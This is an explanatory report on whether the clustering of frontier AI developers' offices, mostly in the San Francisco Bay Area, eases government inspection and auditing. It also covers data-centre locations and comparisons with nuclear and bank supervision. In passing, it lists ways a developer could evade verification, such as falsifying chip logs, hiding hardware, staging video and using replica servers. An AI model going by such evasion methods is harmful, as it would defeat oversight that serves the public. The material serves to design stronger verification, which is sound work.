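# Geographic concentration of frontier AI developers and whether it makes inspections and audits easier

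## What inspecting an AI developer involves, and why clustering might help

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are few of them, and most have their main offices in a handful of cities, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. Governments increasingly want to know whether these companies obey the law and follow their published safety policies. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, and one way to get it is to send inspectors. If the companies are close together, sending inspectors should be cheaper, and the inspections might be better too. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what inspectors would examine and which buildings they would have to visit.

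### Offices, data centres and kinds of scrutiny

A developer's work happens in offices and data centres. In the offices, staff use their computers to access the code and safety records, and they decide when to begin a training run, which tests a model has to pass and whether to release it. The data centres provide the compute (the chips and the processing they do to train and run models), along with the power supply and the network links between chips. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters to data. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

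A developer's office can be far from the chips it uses. An engineer in San Francisco can start a training run in another state, in a data centre that may belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents computing to others. A visitor to the office could read the engineer's instructions to the chips but could not count them. Counting them would require a visit to the data centre, where an inspector who had not seen the instructions could have little idea what the chips were computing.

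Outside scrutiny of an AI developer takes several forms, and how much distance matters depends on the form. In an on-site inspection, officials or their agents visit a company's premises to examine records, equipment or staff. A compliance audit is a structured check of whether a company follows a law, a standard or its own stated policy, and auditors can do it on the premises or remotely. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and usually a desk in its offices. Anthropic has tried this arrangement. The nearest government equivalent is the resident inspector, an official who works permanently at a regulated site, such as a US nuclear power plant.

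Supervision is a broader idea. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes it as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. A supervisor may read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level. The supervisor may then offer informal guidance, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. This description does not specify where the supervisor should be based.

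*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries to the model and read its answers. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. In principle, all three can be provided remotely, but companies have good reason to fear leaks and theft at the deeper levels. The paper suggests either giving auditors monitored company devices or having them work on the company's premises under controlled conditions. Only the second option requires auditors to travel, so a developer's security policy may determine how much travel an audit needs.

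### What an inspector could check in an office

An inspector checking whether a developer followed its own safety policy before releasing a model would begin before the visit by reading the policy, an organisation chart, a list of the models in development and in use, and the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. On site, the inspector would pick one release and trace it back through the release checklist, the log of concerns that staff raised with managers, and the record of who approved what. The inspector would then interview both the people who ran the tests and those who signed off, because staff may work around a policy that looks sound on paper. Finally, a technical member of the team would rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues list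 nearly all of these steps as methods for "moderate assurance", the second-lowest of their four audit levels.

The inspector would also compare the developer's records of how much chip time it gave each job with the training runs it has declared. A large block of chip time that matches no declared run may indicate an undisclosed model. It may also mean that the company has lost track of what its machines are doing, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a finding in itself.

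Testing only the released product would be simpler, but it would miss a lot. A developer keeps many models at once, including early checkpoints, internal research versions, variants for particular customers, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship model's good behavior is poor evidence about the rest. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its governance and safety culture, which auditors would observe mostly in its offices.

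Even so, little of the office work strictly needs a person in the building. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that a company might open to an auditor. Most are documents, logs or forms of access to a model, which a company could send or provide over a secure link. Being there in person helps more with the informal kinds, such as casual conversations with employees, a seat in meetings, and a walkthrough of a process from start to finish, though Brundage and colleagues also allow for virtual walkthroughs. They include short-notice visits to facilities only at the highest assurance level, which aims to catch deliberate deception and which they judge infeasible today. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks querying a model over the internet, reading a limited set of documents and interviewing key staff.

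*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" for a possible agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would work inside the companies with read-only access to messages, work logs, code repositories and compute data. They could also question employees and examine hardware by hand. Companies already log most of this data for their own purposes, so giving inspectors access would take only modest technical work. Hiding a large project would plausibly become very hard if inspectors could read the logs and question the people who wrote them in person. But most of the visibility would come from the read-only access, which inspectors could use from Washington or Beijing as well as on site, so proximity would make only the in-person work easier.

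Office inspections can also fail in ways that proximity would not prevent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a developer could conceal code from inspectors, or finish the sensitive work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer.

### What an inspector could check in a data centre

The checks in a data centre are more physical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls on advanced chips, or for private auditors it might accredit. The company first hands over its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors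 confirm the number of chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and photograph the equipment with time and location stamps. They then write a report that lists any discrepancies and recommends what to do about them.

A 2026 US criminal case suggests that inspectors should not rely on labels. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet, test whether equipment runs, and look for tampered stickers. Having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically is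 a stronger test, but it takes more time.

Inspectors enforcing limits on AI development itself would have more to check. Wasil and colleagues list the site's total computing power, the chip models in use, signs of tampering, security measures, records of large training runs, and activity logs kept by the chips. The logs are especially important because racks look much the same whether they are used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues think data-centre visits could probably detect an unauthorised training run only if the chips kept such logs. The obvious ways to cheat are to falsify the logs and to hide hardware.

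It is easier to find a large data centre than to learn what happens inside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the power draw of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, as 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city. Authorities could send inspectors wherever power consumption looks anomalous. For the time between visits, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that passes through a site's entrances, and cameras pointed at the chips so that nobody can remove or alter them unnoticed.

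Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection of chips as highly effective, but also call it invasive, labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve it for high-risk cases. Live video costs less, but they rate its effectiveness as only medium because a company could stage the scene or feed the inspector synthetic footage. Having an inspector physically present therefore clearly adds something to this check, but the inspector needs to be at a data centre, which weakens the case that having developers' offices close together would help much.

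### The case for clustering

If five frontier developers had offices within an hour's drive of one another, an inspecting agency could rent a floor in the same city. Its inspectors could reach each company by a short drive instead of a day of travel, so they could make frequent, brief visits, perhaps spending an afternoon on one puzzling log entry. If a developer reported an incident in the morning, an inspector could be in the building by lunchtime, before memories faded or staff settled on an agreed account. One lease, one secure room and one support staff would serve all five companies. The agency could also recruit people who have built frontier systems without asking them to move. And because the same team would see five companies handle the same problem within a few weeks, it could more easily spot a weak practice at one of them.

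The argument for being near AI developers is a good one, and governments have acted as if they accept some of it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, has offices in downtown San Francisco as well as in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Commerce Department Plans National AI Center in San Francisco* (2026) reported that a further federal centre there would be closer to the firms behind some of the government's most prominent initiatives. Britain's AI Safety Institute planned its own San Francisco office in 2024 to get closer to the big technology companies, according to The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*. The institute's announcement instead emphasised working with its American counterpart and hiring talent on both sides of the Atlantic. These offices are for testing, policy and recruitment.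 They are evidence that officials value being near the companies, but they don't show whether inspectors find more when they are nearby.

The benefit of frequent visits depends on what inspectors are examining. Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of audits to how quickly their subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep look once or twice a year is enough, and the cost of flying in is small. The behaviour of deployed models can change from day to day, and only automated monitoring, which works from any distance, can keep up. Training runs, releases and serious incidents fall in between, and each calls for a review when it happens. A local office helps most with these reviews. Inspectors don't need one to make a surprise visit, since they can fly in unannounced, but it lets them arrive sooner after the event that prompts the review.

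Auditors and developers draw on the same pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues describe this pool as small, and note that many of its members hold equity in the companies they would examine. Because excluding all of these people might leave too few auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. Wills adds that agencies must compete with industry for the same people and often won't match its salaries. An office in the Bay Area would give agencies more candidates, but it would also place officials in the developers' own job market. That adds some risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of the firms it oversees.

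Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to notice patterns across them and spread good practice. Companies that share an auditor, however, worry that their secrets will reach a rival. Both effects come from sharing an auditor, so they would remain even if the companies were in different cities.

### A worked example

The example below uses an invented but reasonable day rate and trip cost to show how large the saving might be.

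Suppose an agency sends a team of four to each of five developers twelve times a year, for three days each time. That makes 5 × 12 × 3 × 4 = 720 inspector-days, which cost about $1.0 million at $1,400 a day. If every visit needs a flight, the agency also pays for 5 × 12 × 4 = 240 person-trips. Each trip costs $2,500, including $1,400 for a working day lost in transit and $1,100 for fares and lodging. The trips add $0.6 million, bringing the total to $1.6 million. An agency with inspectors already in the cluster would avoid these trips and spend about 37% less.

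The percentage has a simple structure. If *t* is the cost of a trip, *w* the day rate and *d* the length of a visit in days, then

share saved = *t* / (*t* + *d* × *w*).

The percentage saved depends only on the two prices and the length of a visit, not on the number of developers, the number of visits or the size of the team. An agency with fifty developers to visit would have a much larger bill but would still save 37% of it. The table varies the length of a visit and keeps the total at 720 inspector-days.

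| Length of visit | Visits per developer per year | Person-trips | Travel cost | Share saved by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 720 | $1.80 million | 64% |
| 3 days | 12 | 240 | $0.60 million | 37% |
| 6 days | 6 | 120 | $0.30 million | 23% |
| 12 days | 3 | 60 | $0.15 million | 13% |

(Holding the trip cost at $2,500 flatters the long visits slightly, since hotel bills grow with each night.)

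The top row overstates travel costs, because no sensible agency would fly four people to each developer 36 times a year for single days. It would bundle the work into longer stays. The cost figures therefore overstate how much a nearby agency saves on travel, and they understate the benefit of being able to make short visits at all. A distant agency can get most of the saving without a local office by flying its team to the cluster once a month to visit all five developers in turn. This takes 48 person-trips a year instead of 240 and costs $120,000 instead of $600,000. The drawback is that each tour lasts fifteen working days, and the developers visited last may well hear that inspectors are in town.

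The saving is a smaller share of an agency's full budget. An inspector who costs $1,400 a day and works 220 days a year costs about $308,000 a year, and the 720 days of visits would occupy just over three inspectors. An agency with fifty such specialists, most of them analysing documents, testing models and writing rules, would spend over $15 million a year on staff. Travel, at $0.6 million, would be about 4% of the combined total.

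Estimates for real audits support the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that a light audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the most demanding kinds several million dollars a year. Travel in the example costs $120,000 per developer, about 12% of a $1 million audit and a smaller share of a more expensive one. Computing can also cost more than travel. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in credits to run AI models for a single investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI supplied the credits free, but the same sum would pay for 160 of the example's person-trips.

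### Few firms, near offices and the location of compute

"Concentration" can refer to three facts about the industry: how few companies there are, how close together their offices are, and where their computing takes place. People who argue from clustering often switch between these, but the evidence for each is different.

The small number of frontier developers probably helps inspectors the most. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US firms that produce frontier systems at five to ten, and argue that rules should apply to the company as a whole instead of to particular models or uses. With so few companies, an agency can assign a team to each, learn how it operates and compare it with the others, even if the companies are in ten different cities. Examples of regulators in other industries closely monitoring a few scattered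 firms would be evidence that having few firms helps on its own. This advantage would disappear if training became so cheap that dozens of companies reached the frontier, or if the important work moved to organisations too obscure for regulators to know about.

The case that clustering helps inspectors would be stronger if records from other industries showed that inspectors visit nearby sites more often, or find more problems there, after accounting for differences between the sites. It would also be stronger if people on site at AI companies regularly learned things missing from the remote record. The case would be weaker if evaluators working over a secure connection reached the same findings as colleagues on the premises. Spreading research and safety staff over several continents would weaken it too, because the people worth interviewing would often be away from headquarters.

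The location of compute matters for rules that limit the number of chips or the size of a training run. Inspectors can check whether a company ran the safety tests it promised without seeing its chips, but for compute limits the company's office may supply only paperwork, which someone has to check against the hardware. If the largest data centres were within a day's drive of the developers' offices, one field office could serve both. If they are in distant states or abroad, inspectors have to travel however closely the headquarters cluster. Distributed training, which means training one model on groups of chips at two or more separate sites, would add to the number of places they have to visit. Inspectors can also visit only the sites they know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, and that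 this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

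## Where frontier developers and their data centres are

Frontier developers' main offices cluster, most tightly around San Francisco Bay, but their data centres are elsewhere. None of the five largest known AI sites is in California, and each is more than 2,000 km from the main office of the developer it mainly serves.

### Headquarters and research offices

The five developers with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Meta in Menlo Park and Google in Mountain View. xAI spent its early years in Palo Alto, between Menlo Park and Mountain View. The northernmost and southernmost of these offices are about 50 km apart, so an inspector could visit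 all five in a week without flying.

The Bay Area's lead is smaller under a looser definition of a frontier developer. The table adds companies that train large general-purpose models but have less compute, trail the leaders, or do an unknown amount of frontier work. Microsoft and Amazon are in the last group because Epoch AI knows little about the scale of their in-house efforts.

| Area | Developers with their headquarters there |
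|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (before its merger into SpaceX) |
| Seattle area | Microsoft, Amazon |
| London | Google DeepMind |
| Paris | Mistral |
| Beijing | ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Shanghai | MiniMax |
| Shenzhen | Tencent, Huawei |

Google appears twice because it is the biggest exception to the Bay Area pattern. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is headquartered in London, about 8,600 km from Mountain View, and has research staff in both places. Inspectors would probably need to visit two continents to interview everyone behind a Gemini release. xAI is a smaller exception because it now belongs to SpaceX, which is headquartered at Starbase on the Texas coast.

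China's frontier developers are spread across several cities, with no single hub like the Bay Area. Beijing has the most developers. Hangzhou and Shanghai are about an hour apart by train, close enough to count as one cluster. Shenzhen is nearly 2,000 km south of Beijing.

Staff may also work somewhere other than the company's registered address. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, gives the address of its principal executive offices as 548 Market Street, San Francisco, with "PMB 90375", a private mailbox number. The staff work a few blocks away, in several buildings on Howard Street. The company is incorporated in Delaware.

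Frontier developers also have secondary offices. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had five offices in Europe by December 2024 and added a sixth, in Munich, in 2025. Many such offices sell products and deal with local governments, and an inspector would find few safety records there. A few do research, and these weaken the case for a single inspection office.

### What the measures of concentration count

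Published figures on AI activity by city agree that the Bay Area leads, but by very different margins, because they count different things.

Start-up lists show the most geographic concentration. Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* found that 35 of the 43 American companies on the 2023 Forbes AI 50, a ranking of promising AI companies, were in California. But a list of start-ups leaves out Google and Meta, and includes many companies that build products on other firms' models and would never receive a frontier inspection.

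Job postings cover more of the economy than frontier developers alone. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* found that the Bay Area had nearly a quarter of US postings for generative AI jobs in the year to July 2023, and that ten metropolitan areas had over 60%. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) put the Bay Area's share of AI-related postings at 13%. The two figures cannot show a trend, because the earlier one covers only generative AI jobs, while the later one covers every job that asks for AI skills, including those at banks, hospitals and retailers.

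The later study also shows that job postings spread well beyond the places where frontier developers are based. It covered 387 metropolitan areas, and the top 30 had 67% of the postings. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report* reports 22,043 postings in the region in 2024, though none of the developers in the table has its headquarters there. Postings also show whom a company wants to hire, which may differ from the staff it has, and one posting can name several cities.

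A more recent count by the office-space site CoworkingCafe covers November 2024 to the end of 2025. It found that AI work's share of jobs in the San Jose area was more than six times the national average, according to Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area leads AI careers*. This does not measure how much of the country's AI work is there, so a small town with one large laboratory could score higher.

Floor space may be the best public proxy for where frontier developers' staff work. CoStar, a property-data company, reports that Anthropic's latest leases bring it to more than 900,000 square feet in San Francisco, compared with more than a million for OpenAI. Malone Méndez (2026), writing in the property journal The Real Deal, cites a forecast by the broker CBRE that AI firms' offices in the Bay Area will grow from 5 million square feet to 21 million by 2030, with more than 50,000 additional workers.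 If CoStar's and CBRE's figures are comparable, OpenAI and Anthropic already hold nearly two-fifths of the region's AI office space. CBRE earns its money from leasing offices, so its forecast may be too high. Companies also lease space before they hire, so some of these offices may still be empty.

An inspector would most want a headcount by city for each developer's research, safety and computing teams, but public sources contain only small parts of this information.

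### The largest data centres

The best public map of AI computing comes from Epoch AI. In late November 2026 it covered 99 data centres with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity available to computing hardware alone. Texas had 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa 4 each. The table lists the five largest sites and the straight-line distance from each to its developer's main office.

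| Site | Owner | Main known user | IT power | Distance from the user's main office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | xAI, with part rented to Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 2,880 km (Palo Alto) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 3,080 km (San Francisco) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 2,130 km (San Francisco) |
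| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 3,400 km (Menlo Park) |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, possibly with others | 636 MW | 3,500 km (Redmond) |

These five sites have 28% of the mapped power. Companies choose sites more for power, land and fibre links than for closeness to researchers, and many of the newer sites are in the Midwest and South, near large power lines and fibre networks.

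Data centres have clusters of their own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon and Microsoft have sites in the same part of New Albany, just outside Columbus, as Prometheus. Inspectors at a field office in Ohio could therefore drive to hardware belonging to three of the largest owners. Columbus might be a more sensible base than San Francisco for checks on chips.

The ranking of AI data centres by power capacity changes quickly, and the largest sites are close in capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts on 6 November, behind New Carlisle. A few weeks later the estimate was 1,246 megawatts and Colossus 2 led. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimate for Colossus 2 is only 1.2 times its estimate for New Carlisle, so the order could be wrong.

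Analysts find data centres mostly by searching satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. They then count the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and use that to estimate its computing power. Local air-quality permits, which companies need for their diesel generators, often give the address and size of the planned site. In Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts began with a news report that named only the county, searched the images for freshly cleared land, and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

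An inspectorate could do the same, with better images and the power to demand records. But the map has gaps. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range from 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. The largest gap is that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal which developer rents it, or how much of it, because those contracts are often secret.

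Most AI compute is probably not used for frontier development. In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the five leading developers had access to less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic probably at least 1 million, out of a world total of perhaps 16 million in operation. Google owned far more than either, but roughly half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business. So many of the chips an inspector finds at a Google data centre could be working for outside customers rather than training Gemini.

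### National shares of compute

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute by most measures. Estimates for China vary more:

- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives figures from customs records, published in October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.
- An older count of large chip clusters, also by Epoch AI, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15% in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind that dataset, estimates that it covered only 10–20% of global performance.
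- By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This leaves out smuggled chips.

Smuggling may explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies China had around 2 million, or about 10% of the roughly 20 million that chip makers had sold worldwide, which matches the customs figure. The smuggling estimate is uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but it means that the owners of perhaps a third of China's AI chips have a strong reason to hide them from inspectors.

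Chinese sites are also smaller, and at least one prominent site is just as far from its company's headquarters. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 and is around 2,000 km from Huawei's head office in Shenzhen.

Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. This total is less informative about AI, because a modest server hall counts the same as Colossus 2.

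National shares of AI compute matter here mainly because a data centre's location determines which government's officials could enter it. A US inspectorate with full powers at home could reach most of the world's AI compute without leaving the country, though its inspectors would have to travel long distances between sites.

### Anthropic, from its offices to its chips

Enough of Anthropic's business is on the public record to trace it from end to end. Its main San Francisco building is at 500 Howard Street. It also has about 100,000 square feet across the street at 505 and has signed leases at 300 and 400 Howard. An inspector could walk between all four buildings in minutes.

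Other offices are much further away. When Anthropic (2025) announced offices in Paris and Munich, it already had offices in London, Dublin and Zurich and had recently opened others in Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru. It has since added one in Sydney. Most of these are business outposts, and several occupy coworking space, according to Social Workplaces' *Anthropic Grows Global Presence Through Coworking Spaces Across Europe and Asia* (2026). However, Anthropic describes the Zurich office, about 9,400 km from Howard Street, as "research-focused".

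Few of Anthropic's staff worked outside the United States at the end of 2025. Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) puts its European staff at nearly 200, and Social Workplaces gives a worldwide total of more than 1,500 for that year. Europe therefore had at most about 13% of the company's staff, and probably a smaller share of its researchers.

Within the United States, the teams an inspector would want to meet are more spread out than the floor space suggests. Anthropic's *Join our team* page has advertised jobs in San Francisco, New York and Seattle managing compute capacity, and one in San Francisco or New York for a manager of agent prompts and evaluations. A lead for data centre planning could work remotely from anywhere in the country. Inspectors visiting headquarters may therefore not find the staff who know where the chips are.

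Other companies own most of the chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute. It also rents from CoreWeave (a cloud provider), Fluidstack and SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. The table shows the sites that public sources connect to Anthropic and their straight-line distances from San Francisco.

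| Site | Owner or developer of the site | Size | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 3,080 km | Running; 1,925 MW projected for 2028 |
| Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | About 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 | 2,890 km | Rented in 2026 |
| Canton, Mississippi | Amazon | 284 MW | 2,980 km | Running; Anthropic's use unconfirmed |
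| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | 3,700 km | Financed |
| Four more Fluidstack sites, reportedly in Texas, Louisiana and Indiana | Various | 1,050 MW together | 1,900 km or more | Financed |
| Campus in Kentucky | TeraWulf | About 401 MW | Roughly 3,000 km or more | Delivery in 2027 and 2028 |

The most important site is the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* tracks its construction from cleared farmland in early 2024 to seven working buildings in June 2025 and eighteen by October 2026. At the end of 2025 it held about 500,000 H100-equivalents, up to half of Anthropic's total computing capacity. One inspection there would at that point have covered more of the company's computing than inspecting all of its offices.

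Information about the other sites is less certain. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* marks Anthropic's use of the Mississippi campus as speculative. The states listed for the Fluidstack sites come from press reports summarised in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter. Anthropic also rents many chips from Amazon and Google at sites that are not in the table. For the sites in the table, public records seldom show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

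The Memphis arrangement shows how quickly such a list can go out of date. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus gives a price of $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data-centre clusters until May 2029, but either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. Inspectors who planned their visits a year ahead could find a different company using the machines when they arrived.

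The number of parties involved makes Lake Mariner harder to inspect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the contracts. Project companies sponsored by TeraWulf own the buildings, Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity. A separate company created for the deal buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for use at the Fluidstack sites. Google has promised to support the rent if Fluidstack stops paying, and could take over the lease. Opening a rack there might require the cooperation of four companies, only one of which has its headquarters in San Francisco's cluster of AI offices.

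The sites are closer to each other than to San Francisco. New Carlisle is about 800 km from Memphis, and Memphis is about 270 km from Canton. A team could visit all three in one trip, more easily from Memphis than from San Francisco.

### Whether the industry is spreading out

Frontier developers are expanding both in San Francisco and elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken much new office space in the city, and CBRE expects the region's total to quadruple. Anthropic also tripled its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the year to November 2025, and Brookings sees generative AI beginning to reach more US cities. The headquarters cluster is probably growing, but the share of staff outside it may also be rising. Outsiders would need headcounts by city to know whether it is.

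Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Individual data centres are also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both trends mean that inspectors have fewer owners to deal with and more to inspect at each site.

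However, a single developer's compute seems to be spreading over more sites. Outside forecasts quoted in Epoch AI's May newsletter put Anthropic's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from an estimated 1.4 a year earlier. If they are right, New Carlisle now holds about a fifth of the company's capacity, down from as much as half, even though the campus has grown by two-thirds.

The next giant data centres are also planned far from the developers' offices. The five largest that Epoch AI projects for 2027 and 2028 are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. The closest to San Francisco is OpenAI's in New Mexico, about 1,600 km away.

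## What nuclear, banking and securities regulation shows about being close

Government inspectors work at every US nuclear power plant, even though the plants are as scattered as the largest AI data centres. The biggest American banks are mostly in and around New York, and officials there have disagreed about whether examiners should be based inside the banks. Both industries have long used arrangements that people now propose for AI developers. Researchers have also compared how companies behave when a regulator's office is nearby and when it is far away, which gives some idea of how much distance matters.

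### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 54 nuclear power plants and normally posts at least two resident inspectors to each. They are federal employees who live within commuting distance of the plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them a free office on site and to let them in as readily as its own employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

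A resident inspector typically starts the day by reading the control-room logs and attending the morning meeting where managers discuss equipment problems. The inspector then walks through the plant, watches operators test equipment such as a backup pump, and checks whether the company has fixed the faults it promised to fix. Even with residents on site, the programme depends partly on specialists who travel from the NRC's regional offices to cover subjects like fire protection.

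Much of what resident inspectors look for is physical. A small leak or a propped-open fire door may not appear in any log. An AI developer's office has few physical problems like these to find, although a data centre has more.

The NRC stations inspectors at the plants, so its programme depends little on whether the plants are clustered. The main cost is staff, which rises with the number of sites. Two resident inspectors at each of 54 plants makes 108 people. Two at each of five AI developers would make ten, at a cost of about $3.1 million a year if each cost $308,000, as in the worked example above. The cost would be much the same if the five offices were in five different states. Clustering would make it easier to cover for a sick colleague or share a specialist, but residents could be on site every day without it.

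### Teams for large banks

Large banks resemble frontier developers more closely, because there are few of them, their offices cluster, and most of the evidence is in records and in what the staff know. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has twelve regional Reserve Banks, and each supervises the firms in its district. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) reports that in February 2016 twelve of the sixteen largest and most complex firms were in the New York district, which includes New York State, northern New Jersey and part of Connecticut.

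In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading these takes most of the supervisors' time. The supervisors also meet regularly with managers, from the board down to specialists, and ask how they became comfortable with particular decisions. Occasionally they examine one subject in depth.

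Eisenbach and colleagues explain that a bank is responsible for finding and managing its own risks, and supervisors check that its process for doing so is strong. The Federal Reserve also runs horizontal reviews, which examine the same activity or risk across several firms, because a team that studies one bank can miss a danger building up at all of them.

The New York Fed can do most of this with short trips. But the four firms outside its district were in the same national programme, coordinated by a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve. Eisenbach and colleagues describe the system without judging its efficiency, so there is no evidence here that the New York firms were supervised better than the other four.

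Teams of this size are affordable because there are few firms. Assigning twenty specialists to each of five AI developers would take 100 people and cost about $31 million a year at the same rate as before. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, oversees more than 1,300 institutions, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). A team of twenty for each would require more than 26,000 people. The OCC had about 720 examiners for its largest banks in 2018.

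In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise an industry only if no other approach would work, if the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials broad discretion, and if supervision could actually achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, none of which depends on where the firms are.

Countries have made different practical choices about where bank supervisors work. The OCC stations examiners permanently inside the largest banks, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices and visit. Both have broad powers to demand information, so officials who work outside a bank can still see its internal papers.

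In 2013, a team of international regulators, whom the head of the OCC had asked for advice, recommended moving the agency's resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. Joseph Otting, a later head of the OCC, stopped the move because separate offices were expensive and traveling between them and Wall Street banks was a burden, according to *OCC Stops Removal of Inhouse Examiners*.

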